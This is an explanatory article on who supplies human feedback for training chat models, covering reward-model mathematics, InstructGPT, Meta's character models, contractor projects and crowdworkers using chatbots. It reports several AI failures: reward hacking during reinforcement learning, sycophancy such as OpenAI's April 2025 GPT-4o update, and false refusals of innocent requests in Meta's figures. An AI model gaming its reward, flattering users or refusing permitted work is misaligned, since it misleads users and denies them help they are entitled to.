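# Who supplies human feedback for training AI models, and what goes wrong with each source

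## What is human feedback, and who gives it?

Human feedback is any human judgement of an AI model's answers that a developer uses to train the model or to decide whether to release it. It can be an answer someone writes for the model to imitate, a choice between two answers, a rating on a scale, a thumbs-up or a complaint. Much of the behaviour of chat models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude comes from human feedback, including how long their answers are, what they refuse and how readily they express uncertainty.

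Developers need human feedback because the first stage of making a language model, pretraining, doesn't teach it to do what users ask. In pretraining, a model takes in a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. It can then continue almost any text, but it may continue a question with another question, as a web page might. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this gap between predicting the next word and following a user's instructions. It describes InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that was the forerunner of ChatGPT. The method relies on human judgement because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can recognise one.

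A rater is anyone who writes or judges answers for training, whether employee, contractor, specialist or volunteer. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) surveys 95 papers on human feedback. In almost all the papers on large language models, researchers used crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. In at least 13, the authors did some of the work themselves, such as writing starter questions or evaluating the results. When researchers took their data from Reddit or Stack Overflow, those sites' users became raters without knowing it.

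### The training steps

Training on feedback usually begins with imitation. Raters write demonstrations, which are good answers to real or invented prompts, and the developer trains the model further on them to make such answers more likely. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning. Writing demonstrations is slow, though, and they don't show which bad answers are worse than others.

In a comparison, the model produces two or more answers to one prompt, and a rater picks the best one or ranks them all. Kirk and colleagues found that most teams show two answers, though some have shown four and the InstructGPT team showed as many as nine. Few teams let raters reject every answer. This may cause the most problems when raters judge harm, because a rater shown two harmful answers must still pick one as better.

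Asking raters to choose between responses may not be the best way to collect feedback. Two earlier studies in the same survey found scores on a scale more useful than pairwise choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the longer version of the InstructGPT paper, acknowledges that comparisons may not be the most efficient signal and names edits and written critiques as alternatives.

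No developer can afford a rater for every answer a model produces during training. Developers therefore use raters' comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which learns to predict raters' choices and gives any answer a single number as its score. Developers typically build it by replacing the last layer of a language model so that it outputs this score instead of a word.

In the last step, reinforcement learning, the chat model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same loop for ChatGPT. Human raters take no part in this loop. InstructGPT was trained for about 256,000 rounds on about 31,000 prompts without human labels, so whatever the reward model had learned from the raters, good or bad, affected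 the score of every answer. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

### The mathematics of a comparison

The usual reward model rests on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The textbook derivation, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), starts from the assumption that every answer has a hidden strength p, a positive number, and that raters' choices reflect these strengths with some noise. Answer A beats answer B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If we write each strength as e^r, where e is about 2.718 and r may be any number, this becomes

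P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

P(A beats B) is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. Their scores are r_A and r_B, and the sigmoid function, σ, turns any difference z between scores into a number between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is higher by 1, 88% when it is higher by 2, and 95% when it is higher by 3.

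To find the scores, the developer adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters really made come out as probable as possible. In practice this means making the following quantity, the loss, small:

loss(θ) = −E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

Each record consists of a prompt x, the winning answer y_w and the losing answer y_l. Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the reward model, r_θ(x, y) is the score the model gives answer y on prompt x, E is the average over all records, and log is the natural logarithm. A record contributes about 0.31 to the loss if the winner's score is 1 higher than the loser's, and about 1.31 if it is 1 lower.

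Each recorded choice pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 1 − σ(the winner's lead), which is 0.27 when the winner leads by 1 and 0.73 when it trails by 1. A choice that contradicts the current scores therefore moves them most, whether the rater spotted a subtle error or clicked the wrong button.

InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model began to memorise its training data within a single pass. They then kept each prompt's pairs together during training and averaged the loss over them.

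The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing, so a positive score does not mean a good answer. The InstructGPT team had to shift the scores so that the raters' own demonstrations averaged zero. The formula also does not include who the rater was, and its basic version has no way to record a tie. The InstructGPT team dropped ties. *RENEW* (2026), which applies the same mathematics to models that simulate an environment, instead labels a pair 0.5 if the two options are equally good, and 0 or 1 if one is clearly better.

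During reinforcement learning the chat model's training then aims to maximise

r_θ(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the chat model now gives to answer y, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability it gave to the same answer after imitation, before reinforcement learning began. The number β sets how strongly the chat model is penalized for moving away from that starting point. Without the penalty, the chat model could start producing strange text that happens to score well, because the reward model was trained only on comparisons between fairly ordinary answers. Raising the measured reward without delivering what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. For InstructGPT, a β of 0 and a β of 2 both led to poor human ratings, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. The team also mixed in some pretraining text, because reinforcement learning alone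 had made the model worse at several standard language tests.

### Who did what for InstructGPT

OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, its 2020 language model. It has long since replaced both, but InstructGPT is still worth examining because the team published where each piece of its training data came from.

| Training step | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | What raters added |
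|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 11,295 | 1,430 | Written answers |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing; the reward model gave the scores |

Customers supplied four fifths of the prompts behind the comparisons, typing them into the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. OpenAI repeatedly notified them there that it might train on their text. These customers were not representative of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted users from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that this biased the group towards the company's own circles. At least 96% of the prompts were in English.

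The contractors had to write most of the prompts for imitation, since people seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3. They wrote fewer distinct instructions than the total of 11,295 prompts suggests, because the researchers often made several training examples from one instruction by pairing it with different worked cases.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that sells labelled data. They wrote the demonstrations, ranked the answers and later did the main evaluation of the finished model. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, although any two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time.

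Candidates for this work first took a four-part screening test. The researchers flagged texts for sensitive content (anything likely to arouse strong negative feelings), ranked sets of answers, and measured how often each candidate agreed with them on both tasks. They also had candidates write replies to delicate prompts and graded the replies from 1 to 7. Last, because the law did not let them hire by demographic group, they asked each candidate to name the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but the researchers used their discretion in the final choice.

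Three of those four parts measured how closely a candidate's judgments matched the researchers'. This is a sensible way to screen out careless people, but it also penalizes candidates who have good reasons to read a sensitive text differently, and the test had no way to separate the two groups.

Nineteen contractors, a little under half, answered a voluntary, anonymous survey about themselves. About three quarters were under 35. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each and Americans 17%, and the rest came from seven other countries, including Albania and Zimbabwe. The highest qualification was an undergraduate degree for 53% and a master's for 37%. About a tenth had stopped at high school, and nobody had a doctorate. Each person accounts for about five percentage points, so these figures give only a rough picture of a young, well-educated and international group.

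The raters preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion adjustable numbers, to those from GPT-3, with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group through the same firms, without the screening test, and did not use its judgements in training. This group preferred InstructGPT about as often, so the model had not merely picked up the habits of forty people. But both groups came from the same labour pool, and customers did not judge the answers in the main evaluation, so we learn little from the test about whether the people who wrote the prompts would have agreed.

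### Five jobs

"Human feedback" covers five different jobs: writing the rules, supplying the prompts, judging the answers, checking the judges, and deciding how much each signal counts. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote the rules, checked the judges, and decided how much each signal counted. Customers and contractors supplied the prompts, and contractors judged the answers. The jobs are worth separating because each goes wrong in a different way.

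The rules are set out in labelling instructions, which tell raters what counts as a good or bad answer. Ouyang and colleagues, who developed InstructGPT, revised theirs throughout the project and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. They told raters to reward humility about what one can know, and the finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions that had a clear answer. They suspected that the instruction was partly to blame. If so, hiring more or better raters would not have helped, since they would have followed the same instruction. Raters also had to put helpfulness first while the training data was being collected, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the team tested the model by a different standard from the one used in training.

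Errors in the supply of prompts are harder to see because they come from prompts that are missing. InstructGPT sometimes accepted the false premise of a question. Its developers attributed this to a shortage of such questions in the training data, and raters could not have corrected answers they never saw.

People who judge answers usually know less than the person who asked. InstructGPT's raters saw the prompt but not the setting where someone would read the answer, so they had to guess what the customer wanted, though they could skip very unclear tasks. Carelessness is the easiest fault to fix at this stage, because having a second person judge the same pair costs money but exposes much of it.

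The InstructGPT researchers checked raters by comparing the raters' labels with their own. This catches raters who are not paying attention, but not mistakes that the researchers also make.

The relative weighting of reward signals matters even when every signal is sound. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the set of reward signals and their weighting shape how a model behaves at the end of training. In April of that year, it had added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to ChatGPT's training, along with other changes, and later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal.

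One person can do several of these jobs. A user who asks ChatGPT a question and then clicks the thumbs-up has supplied a prompt and judged an answer, without any labelling instructions. A researcher who writes the rules, grades the applicants and picks the value of β has done three of the five jobs, which leaves little in the process to correct that researcher's blind spots.

### Human feedback beside tests and AI graders

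By 2025, raters' comparisons had become one of several training signals. OpenAI said ChatGPT's rewards depended on whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users liked them.

Training needs the least human involvement when software can check whether an answer is correct, as when a maths problem has a known solution or a program has to pass a set of tests. The software can then assign the reward without a human rater. These checks are cheap and avoid rater fatigue, but people still have to choose the problems and write the tests. No such test exists for tact, or for whether a letter of condolence has the right tone.

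A second language model can judge answers of that sort, using rules that people have written. In a 2022 system described by Kirk and colleagues, researchers wrote a list of principles, called a "constitution", and an AI system then gave the feedback during training. A model can also judge answers using a rubric, which is a list of criteria for grading answers to a single task. Models can write demonstrations too. OpenAI, for example, fine-tunes on ideal answers from both people and existing models. Of the five jobs, machines now do part of the judging and some of the writing. The developer's staff still handle the rules, the checks and the weights, and an error in any of these now affects more answers than one rater's error could.

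People also give feedback at the end of the process, before a model is released. At OpenAI, experienced staff spend long sessions with the new model to see whether anything feels wrong. The company also tries the model on a small number of users and compares their clicks and side-by-side choices with those for the old model.

More recent disclosures confirm that human feedback is still used, but not how much it matters. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a form the company filled in for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, lists preference data among the data used for reinforcement learning. It also lists chats and coding sessions from users who pressed a thumbs or feedback button or otherwise gave permission, as well as data from employees' use of internal models. The other sources it lists are private third-party datasets and synthetic data, some of it from Anthropic models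 that are not on the market. For the later Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* again mentions user feedback and bug reports as possible training data.

"Preference data" could mean choices by paid raters, users or an AI grader. Anthropic does not separate them in its summary for Claude Opus 5, so readers cannot tell whether people made most of the preference judgements. The summary also gives no number of raters and no weights. An outside assessment, AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, found that the summary on the whole describes the training data only at a high level, and that it names neither the services that collected user data nor the models that generated the synthetic data. The InstructGPT paper, by contrast, reports the number of contractors and their ages.

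## What do a developer's own staff supply?

A developer's employees usually produce only a small part of the training data, but they set the standards for the other raters. They write the labelling instructions, label the examples used to check other raters' work, and try out new models before release. Occasionally a company also asks its whole workforce to write answers.

### Instructions and answer keys

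When staff tell raters what to look for, they choose which qualities the model is trained to have. InstructGPT's raters had to put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The raters for that model ranked answers by how engaging they were. Careful raters at the two companies might well choose differently between a brief, correct answer and a chatty one.

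In InstructGPT's final evaluation, raters had to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. They could prefer a less truthful or harmless answer only if it was much more helpful, was only slightly worse on those two criteria, and did not concern a high-stakes matter such as a loan application, therapy, or medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they had to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That test favours the polite style of customer service, which may not suit someone who wants a blunt critique of a short story.

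The researchers wrote that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. They had not put these first in training because that would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests, and they had not settled how to do so. The right refusals vary with the application, so they thought each application should probably be able to set its own limits while the model was running. They also worried that the model might learn to refuse innocent requests, a fault known as false refusal.

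Training InstructGPT to put the user's request first probably made its output more toxic in some cases. When the researchers asked for respectful text, InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when they asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's was much more toxic than GPT-3's. There was no second model trained with the opposite priorities, so we can't tell how much the instruction contributed. The mismatch between the priorities in training and evaluation also made the results harder to interpret, because a low harmlessness score could mean that training had failed or that it had succeeded at a different goal.

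Some instructions require raters to judge things they can't know. Early in the project, InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because it forced raters to speculate about how somebody would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group or contained sexual or violent content. Raters can answer these more reliably, but harms that the questions don't cover go unrecorded.

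Each revision also leaves the developer with labels made under older rules. OpenAI's team revised its instructions throughout, but Nie and colleagues kept theirs as constant as they could so that choices made months apart would be consistent. Their reward model trained on data up to December 2024 predicted 74.2% of the choices in a batch from September, slightly more than the September model's 72.5%. They credit the stable guidelines, although they did not test changing ones for comparison.

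Developers also use staff labels as an answer key for checking other raters, as OpenAI did when it screened contractors for InstructGPT. OpenAI wanted 75% agreement from candidates, which may have been a strict target, since researchers in an earlier OpenAI project agreed with one another only about 73% of the time when they compared summaries.

Staff can also shape the data after the raters have finished. Meta's staff filtered out pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis, because the reward model might otherwise have learned to score those features instead of quality.

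### Employees who write answers in bulk

The best-documented case of a company's own staff writing training data dates from 2023. Databricks, which sells data software, had just released a chat model called Dolly, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that people most often asked the company whether they could use the model commercially. They could not, because Databricks had trained it on data that a Stanford team built with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms forbade using such data to build a competitor.

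Databricks held a contest among its 5,000 employees to write new training material. Some tasks asked for opinions, such as why people like comedy films, and others asked employees to extract or summarize information from Wikipedia. The contest produced more than 15,000 records, somewhat more than the 12,725 examples InstructGPT was trained to imitate. VentureBeat reported that "thousands" of employees contributed, so each wrote a handful of records on average. According to Databricks' *Free Dolly* (2023), the company used only this employee-written data to fine-tune Dolly 2.0, a model with 12 billion parameters.

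Thousands of people wrote the data, so no single person's habits could dominate it, but they all worked for one software company, Databricks. The company warned that the data probably reflected its employees' interests and choice of words, and that they did not represent the world's population. It also warned of typos, factual errors and biases carried over from Wikipedia. In its notes on the finished model, Dolly 2.0, Databricks listed trouble with programming, mathematics, dates, factual accuracy and humour, among other things. The employees' writing can't explain all of these problems, because the pretrained model underneath was far smaller than GPT-3. Much stronger open models have since replaced Dolly 2.0.

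In February 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked all employees to spend two to four hours of their week testing Bard, the chatbot now called Gemini, according to Business Insider. Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive in charge of Search, sent them a page of rules and asked them to rewrite wrong answers on topics they understood well. 9to5Google reported that those who did so could earn a badge for their internal profile.

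The rules also covered Bard's manner. Search Engine Land's *Googlers urged to help improve Bard, its AI chatbot* lists several: answers should be polite and casual, use the first person and keep an "unopinionated, neutral tone", and writers should avoid presumptions based on race, nationality or gender. Every writer who follows a shared rule pushes the model the same way, so the rule's effects don't cancel out as some individual quirks do when many people write freely.

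About 80,000 Google employees had tried Bard by the time it opened to the public in March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). If each spent two hours on it, that would be 160,000 hours of work, though some may have tested Bard without rewriting any answers. Pichai still warned employees that "things will go wrong" once more people used it, with good reason, because even 80,000 employees will not think of everything the public will ask.

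Google's method has one clear advantage over Databricks', which is that an employee who corrects an answer is working on a mistake the model really makes, while one who writes from scratch may teach it something it could already do. But corrections depend on the goodwill of busy people. Business Insider's *Leaked messages show Googlers are taking out their frustrations over layoffs* described complaints that the request came soon after Google began laying off roughly 12,000 people, and some employees vented their anger when they tested the chatbot.

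Developers can also collect data from employees without a special request, as Anthropic does from its staff's use of internal models. These prompts come from real work, but only that of people at an AI company.

### Testing new models by hand

Meta, like OpenAI, has people talk to its new models and look for faults. It put each finished version on an internal interface, where user researchers, content specialists and outside data vendors gave feedback, so "internal" traffic in Meta's figures includes people who are not employees. Meta finished the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024, while it had few real users to learn from beyond some small trials.

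Meta also used conversations to compare versions of its model. At each turn of a conversation with a character, raters saw one answer from the old model and one from the new. A random draw decided which answer stayed in the conversation, so that its course would not favor either model. Before the launch, raters preferred each new version to the last only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. Such small gains are easy to miss in casual use, but they accumulated. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model's share of wins rose from 38.5% for version 2 to 46.2% for version 7.

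*Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) reports a remark by the AI researcher John Schulman that sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Schulman called the question understudied and thought the risk was greatest with ordinary users. Employees who test a model on their own opinions could also reward answers that tell them what they want to hear.

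### Where staff differ from users

A developer's own staff know how to get good answers out of a model. For one comparison, two InstructGPT researchers each spent an hour looking for introductory text that would help the older GPT-3 follow instructions. With the best text they found, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time, down from 85% without it. Staff who word requests that skilfully every day will see fewer of a model's failures than newcomers do.

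Lambert sees the same problem across the industry. He writes that many people at leading AI companies use cleverly written prompts or model versions that average users don't have, and that this may keep them from noticing faults in the default product. He offers this as a reasonable criticism but doesn't measure the effect.

Meta's figures on false refusals in internal and user traffic conflict. In the main text of their paper, Nie and colleagues report that false refusals on internal traffic settled at around 20% by version 15, while those on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%. The appendix gives version 15 rates of 14.6% on internal traffic and 20.4% on user traffic, which makes the rate higher on user traffic.

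| Version in Meta's appendix | False refusals, internal traffic | False refusals, user traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 19.8% | 48.8% |
| 12 | 15.5% | 26.5% |
| 13 | 19.1% | 19.3% |
| 14 | 13.0% | 14.9% |
| 15 | 14.6% | 20.4% |

The main text also reports a 25.5% improvement on internal traffic. This matches the appendix, where the rate falls from 19.6% for version 1 to 14.6% for version 15, but is inconsistent with a final rate of 20%. The appendix may therefore be more accurate, at least for internal traffic. If its user figures are also right, a team that watched only internal conversations at version 9 would have missed more than half of the problem.

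Even if the figures were consistent, they would not isolate the effect of being an insider. Meta asked some internal testers to challenge the model mildly to see whether it kept to its character's description, and such challenges may lead to more refusals. To measure the effect, insiders and outsiders would need to do the same task.

### What staff can see that users can't

Staff know what the developer wants the model to do. A user chatting with a gruff detective character may not know that its creator wrote "never breaks into modern slang", so the user can't report it when the character does. Meta's testing interface highlighted the character's traits and instructions. Raters tagged answers that violated them, and wrote a better answer if both of the options shown failed. In conversations where internal users and experts challenged the model, the share of answers that violated instructions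 fell from 26.6% for version 2 of the model to 5.8% for version 8. On a broader set of tests, the drop was smaller, from about 27% to 16% by version 15.

A developer can also ask an employee what was wrong with an answer. A thumbs-down from a stranger might mean the answer was false, too long, or correct but unwelcome. An employee can explain which it was, retry the prompt with a small change, and help write the instruction that raters will follow next time.

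Internal conversations pointed to problems with version 12, Meta's worst release. Nie and colleagues used reward models to compare each new version's answers with the previous version's. Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons on users' prompts, the highest share of any version, but only 43.7% on internal prompts, the lowest. When Meta tested it on real users, use per active user fell by 2.9%, and the measure of how many people used it hardly changed.

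The team concluded that it had fitted the model too closely to the user conversations used to train its reward model. It now treats any win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between win rates on internal and users' prompts, as a warning sign. The gap seems more useful, because versions 11 and 14 also passed 65% on users' prompts and both increased use substantially, while version 12 was the only public release that clearly lost on internal prompts. But only one of the eight releases was bad, so the evidence for either rule is thin.

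People who test by hand can also notice a fault that nobody has thought to measure, but they have difficulty getting the company to act if they can say only that the model seems odd. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, some testers sensed that something was off, but the other results looked good. Lambert estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before such a release, and he argues that AI researchers naturally trust numbers over a gut feeling because their core skill is raising measured scores.

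## What do contractors and crowd workers supply?

Contractors and crowd workers supply far more prompts, demonstrations and comparisons than a developer's own staff could. Crowd workers find tasks on open marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, while contractors join a particular project for weeks or months. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. By September 2026, some of its projects could include more than 10,000, according to an internal document described in Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), a report for the news site 404 Media.

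### From developer to rater

Developers usually buy this work from a data vendor, a company that finds the workers, gives them instructions, checks what they submit and delivers the results. Some vendors find workers through their own platforms (Scale AI has used Remotasks and Outlier, and Surge AI uses DataAnnotation), while others go through recruiters.

In OpenAI's Project Lily, hundreds of contractors rate ChatGPT's answers to real users, as Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026). OpenAI's vendor, Mercor, organises the work through the recruitment firm Crossing Hurdles, according to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*.

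These reviewers see the conversation but not the username. They also see a summary of the user's past chats, which can include personal context and sometimes a location, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. Before reviewers see the text, OpenAI uses software to remove names, addresses and phone numbers, but the company admits that some sensitive details get through. Users don't see this process, and someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably don't imagine a contractor reading their chats.

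A vendor sees what its clients' models do badly. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI left at least seven confidential Google instruction manuals exposed online. The manuals described Bard's weaknesses, such as its difficulty with complex questions, and how contractors should deal with them. Scale had tried to hide which client each project was for, but some files still had Google's branding. Other exposed files labelled individual contractors "high quality" or "cheating".

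The developer receives the finished labels and has to trust the vendor about who made them. The public knows even less. Josh Dzieza's 2023 reporting on annotators, which Longreads summarised, found that the companies buying this data have strong reasons to keep it secret.

Who owns a vendor matters because vendors know so much about competing developers. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale AI and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Within days OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startups Meta deal* (2025). Google left too. Fear of a rival may not explain both departures, since OpenAI said that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of its data and that it had already begun to leave before the deal.

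Axios' *Scale AI CEO Jason Droege pushes "reliability" reality* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Scale had more than 1,300 employees and that its new chief executive wanted customers to see it as more than a data annotation company. Surge AI has sold data to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In 2025 it had about 110 employees and, according to Reuters, contracts with over a million labellers. Vendors also sell other kinds of labels, such as those from Kenyan workers who marked toxic text for OpenAI, and several now compete to supply specialists.

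### One comparison, from prompt to payment

Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* are published sample labelling instructions for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The rater starts with a topic in their own field and writes a prompt about it, with enough context for the model to understand the request. The prompt should be open-ended, not a yes/no question.

The model then returns several answers, and the rater ranks them on helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. An answer is helpful if it follows the rater's instructions and helps with the task. It is accurate if it is correct, doesn't mislead and includes all the relevant information. The rater also explains the ranking in writing, including any trade-offs among the three criteria.

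Suppose a rater assigned to nutrition asks how a vegetarian with low iron should change her diet. One answer gives a full week of menus but gets the dose of iron tablets wrong, while another is correct but vague. A rater who follows the order literally might prefer the answer with the menus. She would mention the wrong dose in her explanation, but the usual reward model learns only from the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. Her warning would not affect the scores unless the developer used the explanations separately.

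Real users ask plenty of yes/no questions, such as whether they can take two medicines together, but the rule about prompts means this workflow would collect few of them. The same person also writes the prompt and judges the answers, an arrangement that John Schulman suspected of encouraging sycophancy.

Mercor also offers a version where the client supplies the prompts and raters only rank the answers. This avoids Schulman's problem, but raters have to guess what the prompt's writer wanted. Project Lily's reviewers have to state their guess by first summarising what the user was trying to do. They then criticise several answers and rate each from 1 to 7.

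Other contractors may review submitted work. Mercor's sample instructions contain no pay terms, but one Project Lily reviewer in North America reported earning more than $50 an hour. Crowd workers often earn a fixed sum per task and may get nothing if the buyer rejects their work.

### Two early public collections

Two large collections from 2022 and 2023 are still useful because their developers published unusually full accounts. The models themselves are long obsolete.

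*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected more than 160,000 comparisons from workers on Mechanical Turk and Upwork. The workers talked with a model that gave two answers at each turn. In ordinary conversations they chose the more helpful answer, and in conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour they chose the more harmful one.

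Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping to get a wide range of views. The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A spot check also found that workers did not always check facts. The model often gave web links that didn't work, and workers let them pass. When Anthropic asked workers to choose the more harmful answer, the resulting data contained examples of what the model should avoid but few thoughtful replies to dangerous requests.

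Meta's collection for Llama 2 was much larger. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, collected in weekly batches so that raters judged answers from recent versions of the model. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and recorded how much better their choice was on a four-step scale. Meta collected only 27,540 demonstrations, having found that a small number of good ones worked better than many poor ones. It also noticed that data from different vendors and platforms led to markedly different models, so a developer can't treat comparisons from different vendors as interchangeable.

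### How the work produces errors

Payment by the task rewards speed. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid $1 on Mechanical Turk for a summary that they expected to take about four minutes, or $15 an hour. At that rate per summary, a worker who finished in two minutes would earn $30 an hour, and one who spent ten minutes checking every detail would earn $6. A time limit has a similar effect on people paid by the hour. Mistakes that take time to find, such as a false citation or an error in a program that nobody ran, are the most likely to remain. Anthropic's dead links fit this pattern, although workers may also have thought that checking links wasn't their job.

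Unclear instructions produce errors even when raters have plenty of time. Mercor's sample definition of harmlessness rules out any physical, mental or social harm. One rater might think a blunt review of someone's first novel causes mental harm, and another might think it is exactly what the writer asked for. Their disagreement would look like carelessness to anyone who saw only the labels. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics, inadequate training and time pressure among the problems data workers face in the United States.

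Instructions also differ between projects. Meta wanted its Instagram characters to be engaging, while Project Lily's reviewers are supposed to steer ChatGPT towards fewer emojis and more restrained language. Some contractors work for several AI companies and may carry habits from one project into another.

Raters who fear having their work rejected have a reason to guess what the checker wants instead of reporting what they think. Researchers who use crowd platforms often admit only workers with an approval rate above 98%. For someone who has completed 100 tasks, a second rejection is enough to disqualify them. An honest but unusual judgement therefore risks their income, and the safest answer is the one most other people would give.

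Honest workers may also lose income because checkers make mistakes. Cox reports that reviewers on OpenAI projects look for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording and very fast work, and must not tell raters what made them suspicious. This secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also keeps innocent raters from responding to the evidence against them. Scale AI's exposed files included contractors whom the company had "mistakenly banned".

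Fatigue probably matters too, but the evidence is thinner. Someone who has read long, similar answers for hours may start to judge them by length or layout. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) tested whether a longer survey would make people more likely to use chatbots and found no significant difference. However, its surveys took five and ten minutes, which is too short to show how raters behave after several hours of work.

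Some workers don't try, or try to do harm. One contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they either choose at random or deliberately pick the worst answer, but wondered how much difference this made among hundreds of raters.

The usual formula for comparisons gives a rough estimate of how much random or reversed ratings shrink the score gap a reward model learns. If one answer deserves a score 2 higher than another, careful raters prefer it 88% of the time. If a tenth of the raters choose at random, the better answer wins 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 84% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of about 1.7 instead of 2. If those raters instead always reverse their honest choices, the better answer wins about 80% of the time and the gap falls to about 1.4.

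The better answer still gets the higher score in both cases, so one saboteur in a large group does little damage unless that person supplied most of the comparisons on some rare topic. A shortcut that many raters share, such as always choosing the longer answer, is more dangerous because it shifts the scores in the same direction.

Even a careful rater can't ask users what they meant. A user who writes "make this better" above a letter to their landlord might want it to be firmer, politer or just free of spelling mistakes. Project Lily's summaries of past chats may help reviewers guess, but they also expose more of the user's life to strangers, and filtering out personal details can remove the context that explains the request. Anthropic limits this kind of review to conversations from users who have turned on a setting to help improve its models. OpenAI turns the corresponding setting on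 by default for its Free, Plus and Pro customers.

### Raters who let a chatbot do the work

A developer that pays for human judgement may instead receive the output of another company's model, or of its own. Veselovsky and colleagues made the first well-known estimate of how often this happens. Around 1 June 2023, they asked workers on Mechanical Turk to condense summaries of medical research to about 100 words, a task they chose because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. Forty-four workers produced 46 different texts.

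To tell the two apart, the researchers trained a small language model on human summaries from before ChatGPT and on 320 summaries by ChatGPT. It classified about 99% of test examples correctly. It rated 21 of the 46 texts (46%) as more likely than not to be synthetic, and 15 (33%) as synthetic with at least 98% certainty.

They also recorded what workers typed and pasted. The stricter version of the test classified all five summaries typed without pasting as human. Of 13 pasted summaries that shared less than a tenth of their text with the original, it classified 10 as synthetic. These checks make the estimate more believable, but with only 46 texts the true rate could easily have been as low as 20% or as high as 61%.

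A larger follow-up by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues that July, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), found that about a third of 168 workers on Prolific had used a chatbot for the same task. The researchers then randomly assigned 720 people to different conditions. An estimated 27.6% used a chatbot when there were no restrictions. That fell to 15.9% when the researchers asked people directly not to use one and showed the text as an image, which made it harder to copy.

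The synthetic summaries kept more of the important keywords than the human ones (40.1% against 31.2%), but they were much more alike. A vendor that measures only the quality of each text could therefore end up rewarding workers who use chatbots. The direct request also had a drawback. Among summaries that still looked human, those from workers who had received the request kept fewer keywords.

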